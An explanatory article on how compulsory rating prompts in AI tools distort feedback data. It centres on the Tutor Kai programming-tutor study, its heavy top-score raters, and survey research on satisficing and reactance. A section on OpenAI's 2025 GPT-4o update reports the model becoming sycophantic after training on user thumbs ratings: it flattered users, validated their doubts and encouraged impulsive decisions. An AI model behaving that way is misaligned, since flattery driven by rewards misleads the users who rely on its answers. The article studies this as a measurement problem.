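# Forced ratings in AI tools: how compulsory feedback prompts distort rating data

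## How AI tools ask for ratings, and what makes a rating forced

A forced rating is a rating that a user must give before software lets them continue. In an AI tool, the prompt usually appears under a chatbot's answer or a coding assistant's suggestion, and the user can't ask another question until they pick a score. Designers do this to get complete data, but some users click the top score without judging the answer, and others reload the page to avoid the prompt. Both reactions distort the average ratings that developers later use to judge the tool.

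### Explicit and implicit feedback

Microsoft's design guidance for AI products distinguishes explicit feedback, which users give on purpose to improve the system, from implicit feedback, which the system gathers from what users do anyway.

Thumbs are the most common form of explicit rating. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features, including ChatGPT and Google Search, and found that 32 had some way to send feedback. The usual design was a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, often followed by a list of reasons to tick and a comment box. Star ratings were unpopular with the 13 eBay users who tried the team's prototype, one of whom complained of "too many shades of gray". Some tools still use longer scales. For example, students using the University of Siegen's programming tutor must rate each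 piece of feedback from 1 to 7, according to *Evaluating the Application of Large Language Models to Generate Feedback* (2024). Other tools show two answers side by side and ask users which is better, which ranks the answers but doesn't score them.

Even a sincere rating can be hard to interpret. Frik and colleagues found that participants disagreed about whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a single generated item referred to that item or to the whole feature. A developer who averages those clicks is mixing ratings of the item with ratings of the feature.

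Implicit feedback takes even more guesswork to interpret. When a programmer accepts a suggested line, deletes half of it or asks for the same thing again, each action is a clue to how good the output was. The user's next message is also a clue. For example, a user who asks the chatbot to label the y-axis of a plot implies that the first plot fell short. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a study of real chatbot logs, gives this example and describes such feedback in its subtitle as "noisy as a learning signal".

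Users' behaviour can also conflict with their votes. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers a web tool in which an AI system reviews research papers. Users could like or dislike each comment, and could separately mark it as resolved. Across 1,360 reviews, they resolved 24% of the comments they had liked and 41% of those they had disliked, so marking a comment as resolved did not reliably indicate approval. Users may do it to clear away comments they find useless, but the counts alone cannot confirm this.

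Users can ignore a voluntary rating without consequence, and nearly everyone does. Coverage, the share of outputs shown that have a stored rating, was about 2.5% for the comments in the paper-review tool. It was lower in Cider Chat, a coding assistant, where *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted thumb ratings on roughly 200 turns, or 0.6% of the total. As an alternative, the researchers scored the sentiment of developers' follow-up messages, which works on any message that comes after an AI response. But the clearest signals, the extreme sentiment scores, were rarer than thumb ratings. About 0.2% of turns were extremely negative and 0.03% extremely positive.

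A tool can increase coverage without forcing anyone to respond by occasionally asking users to rate selected outputs. Microsoft warns that these requests can disrupt users and that the choice of outputs can skew the data. Compulsory ratings seem to avoid this selection problem because the tool asks the same question about every output.

### What teams use ratings for

The simplest use of ratings is monitoring, in which a team tracks the share of thumbs-down from week to week and looks into any jump. Teams also run A/B tests, where some users get a new version, the rest keep the old one, and the team compares how the two groups respond. Ratings can also go into training, where they change the model.

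Ratings can affect a model's behaviour when developers use them in training. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The balance between the signals therefore shapes the model's behaviour. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The update also included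 changes to memory and to the freshness of the data, and OpenAI's early assessment was only that each change "may have played a part".

OpenAI used user reactions again when deciding whether to launch the model. Its A/B tests drew on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, began a full rollback three days after the rollout finished, and called the launch "the wrong call". In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the fault to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

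ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are voluntary, so none of this is evidence about forced ratings. It does make meaningless clicks a more serious problem, because they may affect a model as well as the figures on a dashboard.

Some developers also have a legal reason to collect performance data. Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, which include certain uses in hiring and education, must keep monitoring those systems after they reach the market. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, requires them to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout a system's lifetime. The data may come from the organisations that deploy the system or from other sources. The article does not mention user ratings, so it does not require developers to make them compulsory.

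The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the law less prescriptive by removing the European Commission's power to impose a harmonised template for monitoring plans, partly so that providers could tailor monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

The same amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* lists no postponement for it, which leaves the general date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives that date for one group of product-related systems. But the monitoring exists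 to check compliance with requirements that do not apply yet, so for now the duty has little practical effect.

### Three questions that define a forced rating

Online surveys had the same design feature years earlier. Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys*, call it forced answering, which means respondents must answer each question to proceed. Most survey packages let a researcher switch it on by ticking a box. The milder alternative is a soft reminder, which displays a warning and then lets the respondent leave the question blank. The matching terms for AI tools are hard gate, which blocks the next step until the user gives a rating, and soft gate, which asks for a rating or reminds the user but lets them go on.

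A rating is forced when the tool blocks something the user wants to do next, accepts nothing but a rating, and offers no permitted way out. These three criteria help to classify real interfaces, which blur the line between forced and optional ratings. A user can reload almost any web page, but reloading doesn't count as a permitted way out because the designer didn't build it as one, and the user may lose their work.

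| Design | What the tool blocks | What it accepts | Permitted way out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input box locked until the user picks a score | The next request | A score | None | Forced rating (hard gate) |
| Reminder after an unrated answer | Nothing, once the notice has appeared | A score or no reply | Carrying on | Not forced (soft gate) |
| Pop-up with a small close button | The screen behind it | A score or a click on the button | The close button | Not forced (soft gate), provided users can find the button |
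| Required form with "prefer not to say" | The next page | A score or a refusal | The refusal option | Rating not forced, though a click is (soft gate) |

Pop-ups can be hard to classify as soft or hard gates. SAP's *AI User Feedback*, a set of design rules from the business software company, allows a pop-up to open automatically when an AI task is complete and block the rest of the screen with an overlay. Under the same rules, the user should be able to exit at any time, which makes the pop-up a soft gate. It would still count as one if the exit were a pale grey cross on a white background, but a user who never noticed the cross would in practice face a hard gate. Frik and colleagues found a related fault in existing products, in which it was hard to tell which parts of a feedback form were mandatory. They caution that people who think they have to add details may leave without submitting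 even a thumbs vote. The logs are therefore worth checking to see whether anyone uses the exit.

Décieux and colleagues tested forced questions with a refusal option in a survey experiment. They gave 625 students at two German universities a questionnaire of about 100 items on partnership and sexuality. One group could skip freely. Another got an error page whenever they tried to skip, and a third got the same error page but could choose an option such as "I don't want to answer". Students in the third group declined 1.71 items on average, while those who could skip freely left 1.28 blank, so the refusal option evidently gave students a way out. The design carries over to ratings of chatbot answers, but the rates will not, because these were sensitive questions in a survey. The developer can also see from a stored refusal that the user saw the prompt and declined, whereas a blank could mean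 several things.

The experiment also shows that a requirement to answer does not affect everyone subject to it. Students under full compulsion learned of the requirement only if they tried to leave something blank, and 39% tried. The rest answered every question they reached and never saw the error page. Forced ratings from an AI tool are presumably a similar mixture of scores that users would have given anyway and scores they gave only because they had to, and the two can't be distinguished from the stored number.

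A tool can also require extra input at only one end of the scale. SAP lets designers make the follow-up fields after a thumbs-down mandatory, while a thumbs-up takes a single tap. Users don't have to rate at all under these rules, but a negative rating takes more effort than a positive one. A user who has opened the thumbs-down form can also switch to thumbs-up, which the tool records as a positive vote, and this is quicker than completing the form.

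Forced answering is independent of forced choice, a response format with no neutral option, as Décieux and colleagues point out. A chatbot that shows two answers without a "tie" button but lets the user close the panel forces a choice but not a rating. If a prompt instead blocks the user until they answer on a scale from 1 to 7, the rating is forced, but the user can still pick the midpoint. Frik and colleagues deliberately used forced choice when they asked eBay staff to assess feedback tools. Their four-point scale had no middle, so every score had to be either positive or negative. A compulsory thumbs vote combines forced answering with forced choice, so a user with a mixed opinion can neither express it nor abstain.

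### Selection bias and measurement error

Ratings can mislead because some are selectively missing or because those collected are inaccurate. The first problem, selection bias, is error that arises when the outputs or users with ratings differ from those without. Microsoft warns of a common version, in which people with moderate views do not bother to rate. Suppose a tool gives one answer to each of ten users who, if they thought about it, would score three of the answers 7, six of them 4 and the last one 1. The true average is 4.6. If the six moderate users don't rate, the tool stores three 7s and a 1, which average 5.5 even though every rating is sincere.

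Measurement error is the difference between the rating a user records and the one they would have given with attention. Suppose the same ten users face a hard gate, and two of the moderate ones click 7 to get past the prompt without judging the output. Those two clicks are reflexive ratings. Coverage is now complete, but the average is 5.2, still 0.6 too high.

The two errors can occur together. Suppose the user with the worst answer reloads the page instead of rating it. This is a skipped rating, meaning the tool showed an output but stored no score for it. The remaining nine ratings average about 5.7, which is further from the true 4.6 than the four volunteers' average was, even though coverage is now 90%.

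## The programming tutor whose students had to rate every answer

Both problems occurred together in a course at the University of Siegen in Germany. Sven Jacobs and Steffen Jaschke, computer science education researchers there, built a web-based programming tutor called Tutor Kai and gave students access to it for one semester. They reported the results in March 2024 in *Evaluating the Application of Large Language Models to Generate Feedback*. The tutor's feedback came from gpt-4-0314, the first version of GPT-4, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The students' reactions to the compulsory rating are less likely to be out of date.

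### How the tutor collected ratings

A student picks one of the week's tasks, writes a solution in the code editor and runs it. Tutor Kai compiles the program and runs unit tests, small automatic checks that compare what the program does with what it should do. The student sees the compiler's error messages and the test results as text. This is often too little for a beginner, because a failed test shows that the program is wrong but not why.

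The student can then request feedback. Tutor Kai sends GPT-4 the task, the programming language, the student's code, the compiler output and the test results. It also instructs the model to act as a friendly first-semester teacher, to limit what it reveals so that students still have to solve the problem themselves, and never to write code. The reply appears on the same page, and the student has to rate it from 1 to 7 before submitting new code.

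A student who has just read a hint about a bug wants to change a line and run the program again, but must rate the hint first. The rest of the process was optional. Jacobs and Jaschke offered the tutor by email for voluntary use, and students who ran code without requesting feedback had nothing to rate. The ratings therefore come from students who chose to use the tutor and ask it for help.

### Coverage of 74% despite the gate

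Tutor Kai was tried by 51 students on 26 tasks. They submitted code 3,159 times and received 1,684 feedback texts, a little over one for every two submissions. Use was very uneven. Of the 51 students, 25 used the tutor at least ten times, and 12 of those used it more than 100 times.

Students rated 1,243 of the 1,684 texts, or 74%. That is far more than the 0.6% and 2.5% rated with voluntary thumbs in the coding assistant and the paper-review tool described earlier, but low for a rule with no official exceptions. Jacobs and Jaschke attribute the 441 missing ratings to students who reloaded the page to avoid the question.

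Reloading may not account for all the missing ratings. The gate blocked only the next submission, so a student who read the feedback and then stopped working never had to rate it. A student who found a hint useful would normally run the corrected program to check it, and would have to rate the hint first, unlike one who gave up or carried on in a different code editor. If many students left this way, a disproportionate share of the unrated texts would be unhelpful ones. But some students asked for feedback on programs that were already correct, and they too had no reason to submit again. The published totals don't distinguish these cases. Depending on what ratings the 441 unrated texts deserved, the average over all the feedback could be anywhere from about 4.4 to 5.9.

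### Four students and half a point

The ratings students gave averaged 5.54 out of 7. Jacobs and Jaschke noticed "four students with more than 100 ratings" who almost always chose the top score. Without those four, the average falls to 5.05, the figure used in the paper's conclusion.

In interviews, students said the compulsory rating interrupted their work and broke their flow, so they immediately gave the highest score in order to continue. The interviews are the study's most direct evidence of these reflexive ratings. The paper doesn't state how many students the researchers interviewed, or whether the four heavy raters were among them.

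The published figures allow a rough check on how much those four contributed. Assume that every rating counts equally in both averages. The 1,243 ratings then add up to about 6,886 points. If the four students gave *k* ratings between them, and every one was a 7, then the average of the rest is

(6,886 − 7*k*) / (1,243 − *k*) = 5.05

which gives *k* ≈ 312, or 78 ratings per student. This doesn't fit the most natural reading of the sentence about them, in which each of the four gave more than 100. On that reading they gave at least 404 ratings. The other 839 ratings, at an average of 5.05, account for 4,237 points, and this leaves 2,649 points for the four students, an average of about 6.6. Rounding in the published averages cannot explain the difference, since it moves the figure of 312 only to somewhere between 307 and 318.

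| Ratings given by the four students | Share of all ratings | Average they must have given |
|---|---|---|
| 312 | 25% | 7.0 |
| 404 | 33% | 6.6 |
| 500 | 40% | 6.3 |
| 600 | 48% | 6.1 |

The wording allows either reading. If the four students passed 100 ratings only as a group, they could have clicked 7 every time. If each of them passed 100, they must sometimes have picked a lower score, and about 60 ratings of 4 among 404 would be enough to produce the average. A total far above 404 is hard to reconcile with "almost always", because at 600 ratings nearly a third would have to be 4s. The paper doesn't give the distribution of ratings per student, which would settle the question. On either reading, fewer than one in twelve students supplied at least a quarter of the ratings and raised the average by half a point.

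The true average could be higher or lower than 5.05. A student who asks for feedback more than 100 times presumably gets something out of it, so some of the 7s that were removed may have been sincere. The adjusted figure also still includes any student with 20 or 30 ratings who clicked 7 to get past the prompt. Dropping four students shows how much the average depended on them, but not how many ratings were reflexive.

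### Students' ratings against experts' judgements

In *Evaluating the Application of Large Language Models to Generate Feedback*, experts also reviewed all 137 feedback texts from three of the 26 tasks. They recorded whether each text mentioned at least one actual issue in the student's code, whether it mentioned all of them, and whether it made wrong suggestions, invented problems, proposed unnecessary changes or included code.

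| Task | Feedback texts | Average student rating | Found at least one issue | Found all issues | Made a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital-Value (Python) | 97 | 6.3 | 75% | 51% | 14% |
| Maximum-Value (Java) | 25 | 5.4 | 100% | 92% | 4% |
| Sum (Python) | 15 | 4.8 | 100% | 87% | 7% |
| All three | 137 | 6.0 | 82% | 62% | 12% |

One cell differs from the published version. The paper gives 87% as the share of all texts that found at least one issue, but its count is 113 of 137, or 82%.

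Students gave their highest ratings to the task with the least complete feedback. In that task, Capital-Value, they had to write a recursive function, one that calls itself, to calculate what €1,000 grows to after a number of years at a fixed interest rate. Only about half the feedback texts covered everything that was wrong, and one in seven gave a wrong suggestion, yet the average rating was 6.3. Jacobs and Jaschke say only that no positive correlation is evident between the experts' categories and the ratings. The data don't support a stronger conclusion, such as that the ratings were worthless.

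The comparison covers only three tasks, and two of them have very few ratings. The 4.8 for Sum is an average of at most 15 ratings, possibly fewer, since the paper doesn't break down the missing ratings by task. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, an average of 15 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.5, and the difference between Sum and Maximum-Value could easily be due to chance. The order also isn't fully reversed, because Maximum-Value is ahead of Sum on both the ratings and the share of texts that identified all the issues.

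The tasks also differed in ways that affect the experts' figures. Capital-Value had faulty unit tests, which expected results accurate to the twelfth decimal place and so failed some correct programs because of rounding. GPT-4 then received a correct program with a report that it was wrong, and in several cases it described errors that did not exist. All eight of the invented problems came from this task. Correct programs have no real issues to find, so the faulty tests may have lowered the 75% and the 51% as well. Difficulty probably played a part too. Finding the larger of two numbers is much simpler than recursion with compound interest, and a student who is badly stuck may be grateful for one correct pointer even if the feedback misses a second bug.

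The task averages do not appear to exclude the four heavy raters, and the paper doesn't show how their ratings were spread across tasks. If half of the ratings for Capital-Value were 7s from those students, the other half would average 5.6, close to the 5.4 for Maximum-Value, and most of the gap between the two tasks would disappear. This is only an illustration, but the published figures don't rule it out.

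Students and experts can disagree even when both are paying attention. Phung, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints*, studied GPT-4 hints in an online data science course at the University of Michigan. The tool asked students to mark each hint as helpful or unhelpful, and they rated 139 of 158 hints. The paper describes no requirement to rate a hint before continuing. Two experienced Python teachers later judged the same hints, counting one as high-quality only if it was correct, informative and easy to understand, and left the student some work to do.

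The students and experts agreed on 65.5% of the hints, a weak result given that they would have agreed on about 53% if each had given the same number of positive and negative ratings at random. In 37 of the 48 disagreements, the experts approved of a hint that the student found unhelpful. For example, one student was trying to combine several spreadsheets and wondered what to do about a file with only one sheet. The hint was a question about whether the file path was correct. The experts, who could see the code, rated it as high-quality, but it was unrelated to the student's question. In ten other cases the student apparently wanted more detailed help than the hint was designed to give, and in four the hint added nothing to the earlier ones.

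The same kind of mismatch could affect Tutor Kai, because the experts deliberately judged each feedback text by itself, while a student rates the fourth text on a task with the first three in mind. Jacobs and Jaschke had considered following each student's sequence of submissions to see whether the feedback helped, but they couldn't rule out that students were also getting help elsewhere.

The Michigan students, however, were stricter than the experts, whereas the Siegen students gave high scores to feedback that was often incomplete. Phung and colleagues did find 11 hints that students liked and experts did not. Most were partly wrong, and the students may have used the correct part to fix their programs. So students could well have given a sincere 7 to an incomplete text on Capital-Value, though there is no way to tell how many of the 7s were sincere.

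### What the Siegen study could not measure

The study was designed to evaluate feedback from GPT-4, and the problem with the ratings was a side finding. It had no comparison group that rated voluntarily, so we can't know what the average rating or the coverage would have been if rating had been optional. Randomly assigning half the students to an optional version of the same prompt would have shown the difference.

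The paper doesn't report click times either. A 7 given half a second after a six-line text appears is almost certainly reflexive, while a 7 given after 40 seconds could be anything. The paper also doesn't report a log of reloads, which would have shown which texts students avoided rating and whether the same few people were responsible for most of the reloads. The study therefore shows that both reactions occurred in a real course, but not how often. The interviews explain why some students clicked the top score, but not how common this was among the 47 students who remained in the adjusted average.

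Jacobs and Jaschke described students' willingness to rate as "problematic", although a rating took a single click. They warned that students who must evaluate everything may look for ways around it and distort the data, and they left open how to improve this without disrupting students' work too much. Designers can easily underestimate the burden because each rating takes so little effort, but a student who requests feedback 100 times has to stop and make 100 judgements, each just before trying out a fix.

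### How the team collected opinions afterwards

The next study of the tutor relied on a questionnaire and on students' own choices. In *Leveraging Lecture Content for Improved Feedback*, Jacobs and Jaschke (2024) added a second type of feedback that drew on transcripts of the course's lectures. The model identified which concepts a student seemed to be missing, searched the transcripts for relevant passages, and wrote feedback with links to the matching moments in the lecture videos. Fifteen students used the tutor in a voluntary exam-preparation workshop and over the following three weeks. Each time they wanted feedback, they chose whether it would include lecture content.

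Students requested 574 texts and chose the plain version for 478 of them, or 83%. The questionnaire suggests that speed explains this preference better than quality does. Most students said that the lecture version's links were helpful and led them to the concepts they needed. But students also complained that its first words took about 18 seconds to appear, compared with one or two seconds for the plain version. Several said they used the plain version for easy problems and the lecture version for hard ones.

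Students had to pick a version anyway, so the researchers got a record for every text without asking an extra question. But students chose before reading anything, so the record reflects which version they expected to be worth the wait rather than how good the text turned out to be. The questionnaire gave some of the reasons, but it covered the whole experience at once, and not everyone answered every item. Because there were only 15 students, Jacobs and Jaschke regard the results as trends only. The paper reports no ratings of individual texts, so readers cannot tell which replies students found poor.

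Later work on Tutor Kai moved into the laboratory. In *That's Not the Feedback I Need!*, Jacobs, Kempf and Kiesler (2025) collected helpfulness scores in interviews after an eye-tracking session. In *Student Engagement with GenAI's Tutoring Feedback*, Jacobs, Haas and Kiesler (2025) had 20 students think aloud while they worked, then rate the types of feedback in a questionnaire at the end. Thinking aloud captured reactions to 380 individual pieces of feedback without a rating prompt. Students who voiced understanding tended to go on to improve their code, and those who disagreed or wanted more information tended to open another piece of feedback. The method could hardly run for a whole semester, since each student had a two-hour slot with an instructor present.

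None of these later papers describes a rating gate in the tutor. The team doesn't explain the change, so attributing it to the first study's distorted ratings would be a guess. The new research questions were about attention and engagement, which required different data anyway.

### Other tools that ask about each output

Published accounts of AI tools with a forced rating on every output are rare. The closest match to Tutor Kai is a controlled user study. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) presents a chatbot that estimates how much a user knows about a topic from the question's wording and the user's typing rhythm, then adjusts its answer. Forty students used it for tasks in chemistry, computer science and business, and had to rate each response out of five stars. They submitted 1,270 queries, about 32 each. Average satisfaction was 3.71 for ordinary answers and 4.36 for answers adapted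 to the user's expertise.

This study required ratings much as the Siegen tutor did, but Park and colleagues had recruited their participants to try a chatbot and evaluate it, while the Siegen students had come to finish their programming exercises. A forced rating is probably less of a nuisance to people recruited to evaluate a tool, so the ExPerT results are weak evidence about how people behave when a commercial or classroom tool imposes one.

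Two studies from the Warsaw University of Life Sciences come closer to ordinary use, although neither makes clear whether students had to respond. The first, *Large Language Models (GPT) for automating feedback on programming assignments* (Pankiewicz and Baker, 2023), added hints from GPT-3.5 to a practice platform for the programming language C#. Every hint came with a request to rate its usefulness from 1 to 5, and 46 students gave 1,442 ratings over nine weeks. The paper doesn't give the number of hints, but students with access to them submitted code 2,846 times, and at least 879 of those submissions were successful and so produced no hint. That leaves at most 1,967 hints, so students rated at least 73% of them, about the same share as in Siegen.

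These students also spent an average of 40 seconds longer after each attempt than a control group without hints, which Pankiewicz and Baker attribute to reading the hint before rating it. It is therefore unlikely that most students rated the hints without reading them, though a few may have.

The way they reported the ratings also guards against the problem of the four heavy raters. They took each student's median rating and found that 46% of students had a median of 4 or 5, and 19% had a median of 1 or 2. A student with 150 ratings counts once, the same as a student with five. If Jacobs and Jaschke had summarised their data this way, the four heavy raters would have counted as four people out of 51.

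Pankiewicz and Baker (2024) asked for ratings less often in the second study, *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance*. Beginners received GPT-4 hints about compiler errors, and the platform requested a rating only after every fifth hint. It also showed students a short mood survey at random after about one submission in six, because more frequent questions might irritate them. The platform gave 1,222 hints and collected 213 usefulness ratings from 25 students. At one request per five hints, it made at most 244 requests, so students answered at least 87% of them.

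## Reflexive ratings: why people click the top score without judging

Some of the Siegen students rushed their ratings because they wanted to get back to their code. That doesn't explain why they chose 7, since a 1 or a 4 would have let them continue just as quickly.

### What makes a top score reflexive

A rating is reflexive when the user clicks a score to get past the prompt without judging the output, so a better or worse output would have received the same score. A top score alone doesn't show that a rating was reflexive, since users also give top scores out of enthusiasm, politeness, leniency or a habit of agreeing. Suppose a programming tutor shows students the statement "This hint was helpful" and asks how much they agree, from 1 to 7. Five students receive a hint that identifies one of the two bugs in their program, and all five click 7.

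| Student | Type of rating | Why the student clicked 7 | Score for a useless hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Reflexive | Wanted to run her program and didn't read the hint | 7 |
| Ben | Honest enthusiasm | Had been stuck on that bug for an hour | 1 |
| Chloe | Politeness | Thought the hint deserved a 4, but knows the lecturer who built the tutor | 5 |
| Dev | Leniency | Gives a 7 to any hint that is partly right | 3 |
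| Emma | Agreeing by habit | Tends to agree with any statement on a form | 7 |

Ben, Chloe and Dev's scores depend on the hint, so their average would fall if the hints got worse, while Ada's score would stay the same. Chloe and Dev still make the tutor look better than it is. Chloe would be a borderline case if she were polite enough to give every hint a 7, because her ratings would then be as uninformative as Ada's. But she would still have an opinion that she might reveal in an anonymous survey, whereas Ada never formed one.

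Emma also rates without judging the hint, but her score depends on the wording. If the tutor displayed "This hint was a waste of time", she would agree with that too, and the tool would record a complaint. Psychologists call this habit acquiescence. *Survey Research*, a review by the psychologist Krosnick (1999), reports that across ten studies an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Acquiescence also affects yes/no questions, so it could inflate the answers to "Was this helpful?". A plain scale from 1 to 7 doesn't present a statement for Emma to agree with.

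### Satisficing: saving effort

Satisficing means giving an answer that is good enough to move on, with less effort than a careful answer requires. In Krosnick's account, respondents who answer carefully work out what the question means, search their memory for relevant information, combine it into a judgement, and match that judgement to one of the options. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps carelessly, while in strong satisficing they skip the memory search and the judgement and pick an option that looks reasonable.

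A reflexive rating is a form of strong satisficing, in which the user scores an AI output without judging it. Weak satisficing distorts the data less, because a user who skims a hint and picks a rough score will still mark down an obviously bad hint.

Krosnick expects more satisficing when a question is hard and when respondents are less able or less motivated to answer it. Tutor Kai's prompt was harder than it looked, because students had to rate a hint before they could test whether it was right. Beginners also have little basis for judging an explanation of their own mistakes. As for motivation, Krosnick describes respondents who satisfy their wish to be helpful after a few questions and then tire, and Tutor Kai asked the same question after every piece of feedback for a whole semester.

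The evidence for these three conditions comes from surveys, and it is stronger for ability than for motivation. Several of the studies in Krosnick's review found that the order of the options swayed people with weaker cognitive skills more than others, which is what satisficing would produce. But one study found that the order had no stronger effect on people who considered the topic unimportant. The results on fatigue conflict. One experiment found larger order effects as respondents tired, while another found that effects on rating scales were no larger late in a questionnaire, so it is uncertain how much more careless a user's hundredth rating would be than their tenth.

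If respondents satisfice, they click the easiest acceptable answer, which need not be the top score. Krosnick's examples of "safe" answers include the neutral point of a scale and "don't know", and some respondents may pick at random. By that logic, a student in a hurry could just as easily click 4.

### Reactance: resisting the demand

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance, the urge to resist, or to restore one's freedom, when someone takes a choice away. Sensenig and Brehm (1968) write in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* that reactance works against pressure to comply and, if strong enough, makes people move in the opposite direction.

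They tested this on 90 women taking introductory psychology at Duke University. Each student expected to write short essays on five issues, the first of which was whether to end federal aid to church-run schools. She then received a note, supposedly from another student, about which side they would both take on that issue. Some notes stated a preference and asked whether it was all right, while others announced a decision. The note always named the side the student already favoured.

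Students who got the polite note moved 1.4 points further towards that side on a 31-point scale. Those who got the blunt note but expected to choose freely on the other four issues hardly moved. Those who got the blunt note and expected the other person to decide on all five issues moved 4.2 points away from their original opinion. Both blunt-note groups had received only one note when they gave their opinions again, so the difference came from the prospect of further orders. In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, however, expecting further demands made no significant difference, which they attributed to a weak manipulation.

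A hard gate on every output resembles the condition that produced the strongest reaction, since users know that another prompt will follow the next answer. But reactance depends on losing a freedom that people believed they had, so an update that makes a familiar thumbs prompt compulsory should provoke more of it than a gate that users have known since their first day. The demand is also minor, since it takes only one click. Sensenig and Brehm point out that reactance often only weakens compliance, partly because people care little about their freedom over unimportant matters.

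Reactance theory predicts that users who resist will refuse to rate or will spoil the answer, perhaps with a random score or an unfairly low one. Mazis (1975) found that people forced to switch from their preferred detergent brand thought less of no-phosphate detergents, relative to phosphate ones, than people who could keep their brand. If rating gates worked the same way, forced ratings would be too low.

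Satisficing explains the Siegen students' hurried top scores better than reactance does, because they said they wanted to get back to work. Reloading the page fits reactance better, because it takes more effort than clicking a number. But an irritated student might also click 7 in protest, knowing that a meaningless 7 spoils the data as much as a meaningless 1.

### Why the cheapest click is often the top one

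In some tools a low score takes extra taps, which gives anyone in a hurry a good reason to choose the top one. SAP's rules, for example, let designers require a form after a thumbs-down. But the rules only establish that such designs exist, and SAP gives no data on whether the extra taps change how people vote. Extra taps also can't explain the ratings in Siegen, where every score took a single click.

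The position of the buttons may matter too. Krosnick suggests that many people who read the options on a rating scale in order choose the first one they find acceptable. Nearly all the order effects that researchers have found in rating scales favour the earlier options. This would help a thumbs-up placed to the left of the thumbs-down, but on a scale that runs from 1 on the left to 7 on the right, it would produce too many low scores. Position could explain the 7s in Siegen only if the top score came first or was closest to the cursor. A developer could test for a position effect by reversing the scale for half the users.

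A third explanation is that users like the tool overall and repeat that opinion whenever the prompt appears. The best evidence for this kind of shortcut comes from *Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987), which used data from a national survey of American adults. Interviewers showed about 470 people a list of 13 qualities in children, such as honesty and good manners, and asked how important each one was. Because every quality was desirable, Krosnick and Alwin expected people who wanted to save effort to give them all the maximum rating.

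Almost 10% of respondents gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and another 11% did so for all but one or two. People with less education varied their ratings less and gave higher ones on average, as the theory predicts, although both correlations were weak (0.25 and −0.16). Parents, who presumably cared more about the topic, were no more discriminating than other people. The study had no separate measure of effort, and some respondents may have sincerely believed that all 13 qualities were extremely important.

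The same shortcut in a programming tutor would produce a long run of 7s. A student who has found the tutor useful for weeks already has an opinion of it and can click 7 without reading the latest hint. That rating is reflexive, because a worse hint would have received the same 7, but it sincerely expresses what the student thinks of the tutor. A student who disliked the tutor could also click 1 every time, but Tutor Kai was voluntary and such students could stop using it, so those who kept seeing the prompt probably liked it.

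This is the best-supported explanation for the Siegen 7s, though the evidence comes from a survey about children, not from rating prompts. Researchers could test it directly by asking users once for their overall opinion of a tool and checking whether their repeated score matches it.

### High ratings without a gate

Students also rated Tutor Kai highly without a gate. In the 2025 eye-tracking study, Jacobs and colleagues paid 11 students €20 each to spend an hour on six Python tasks. The tutor was by then using a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Students could request as much feedback as they liked, and they requested 171 texts in all.

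The researchers counted a text as helpful if eye-tracking showed that the student had read the relevant part, and the student then either said something that showed it had helped or improved the code in a directly related way. For example, one student read that the function had no return statement, said "of course" and added one. By this measure, 49.7% of the texts helped. In most of the other cases, the student read the text but made no progress with it. Sometimes the explanation relied on a concept the student didn't know, such as a loop, and sometimes the student understood the solution but didn't know how to write it in Python.

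In the interview afterwards, students rated the helpfulness of the feedback at 8.59 out of 10 on average, and nobody gave less than 7. Each student gave this rating once, in conversation, with no next step to unlock, so scores can be high without a gate. The interview average is 84% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest, compared with 76% for the original Siegen average of 5.54 out of 7. The two studies differed in their students, tasks and model, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the gate, but the interview ratings do show that a high average alone is poor evidence of reflexive rating.

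The figures of 8.59 and 49.7% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. The success rate counts each text once, so students who asked for more feedback influence it more, while the interview average counts each student once. A score of 8 also doesn't mean that 80% of the texts were useful. Suppose a student requests four hints, of which two waste a minute each and two save an hour each. Only half of the hints helped, but the student could sincerely give the session a 9.

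The students could also compare the AI feedback with the compiler's output, the tutor's other source of help. Only 17.4% of the 287 compiler messages helped by the same measure, so feedback that works half the time is a large improvement. All 11 students also said the AI feedback made them more motivated to solve the tasks, which is a reason to like the tutor that the success rate of individual texts doesn't measure.

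Politeness may still have raised some of the ratings, since an instructor was in the room throughout the session and four students reported feeling embarrassed about their code and thoughts while being observed. Only 43.0% of the texts were immediately useful to the six students with little or no programming experience, compared with 60.9% for the five with more. Yet the beginners' overall satisfaction ratings averaged 8.9, and the experienced students' about 8.2. Three of the beginners gave a 10 after solving two of the six tasks. With so few students, the difference in ratings could be chance, but there is no sign that the students who got less out of each text rated the feedback lower.

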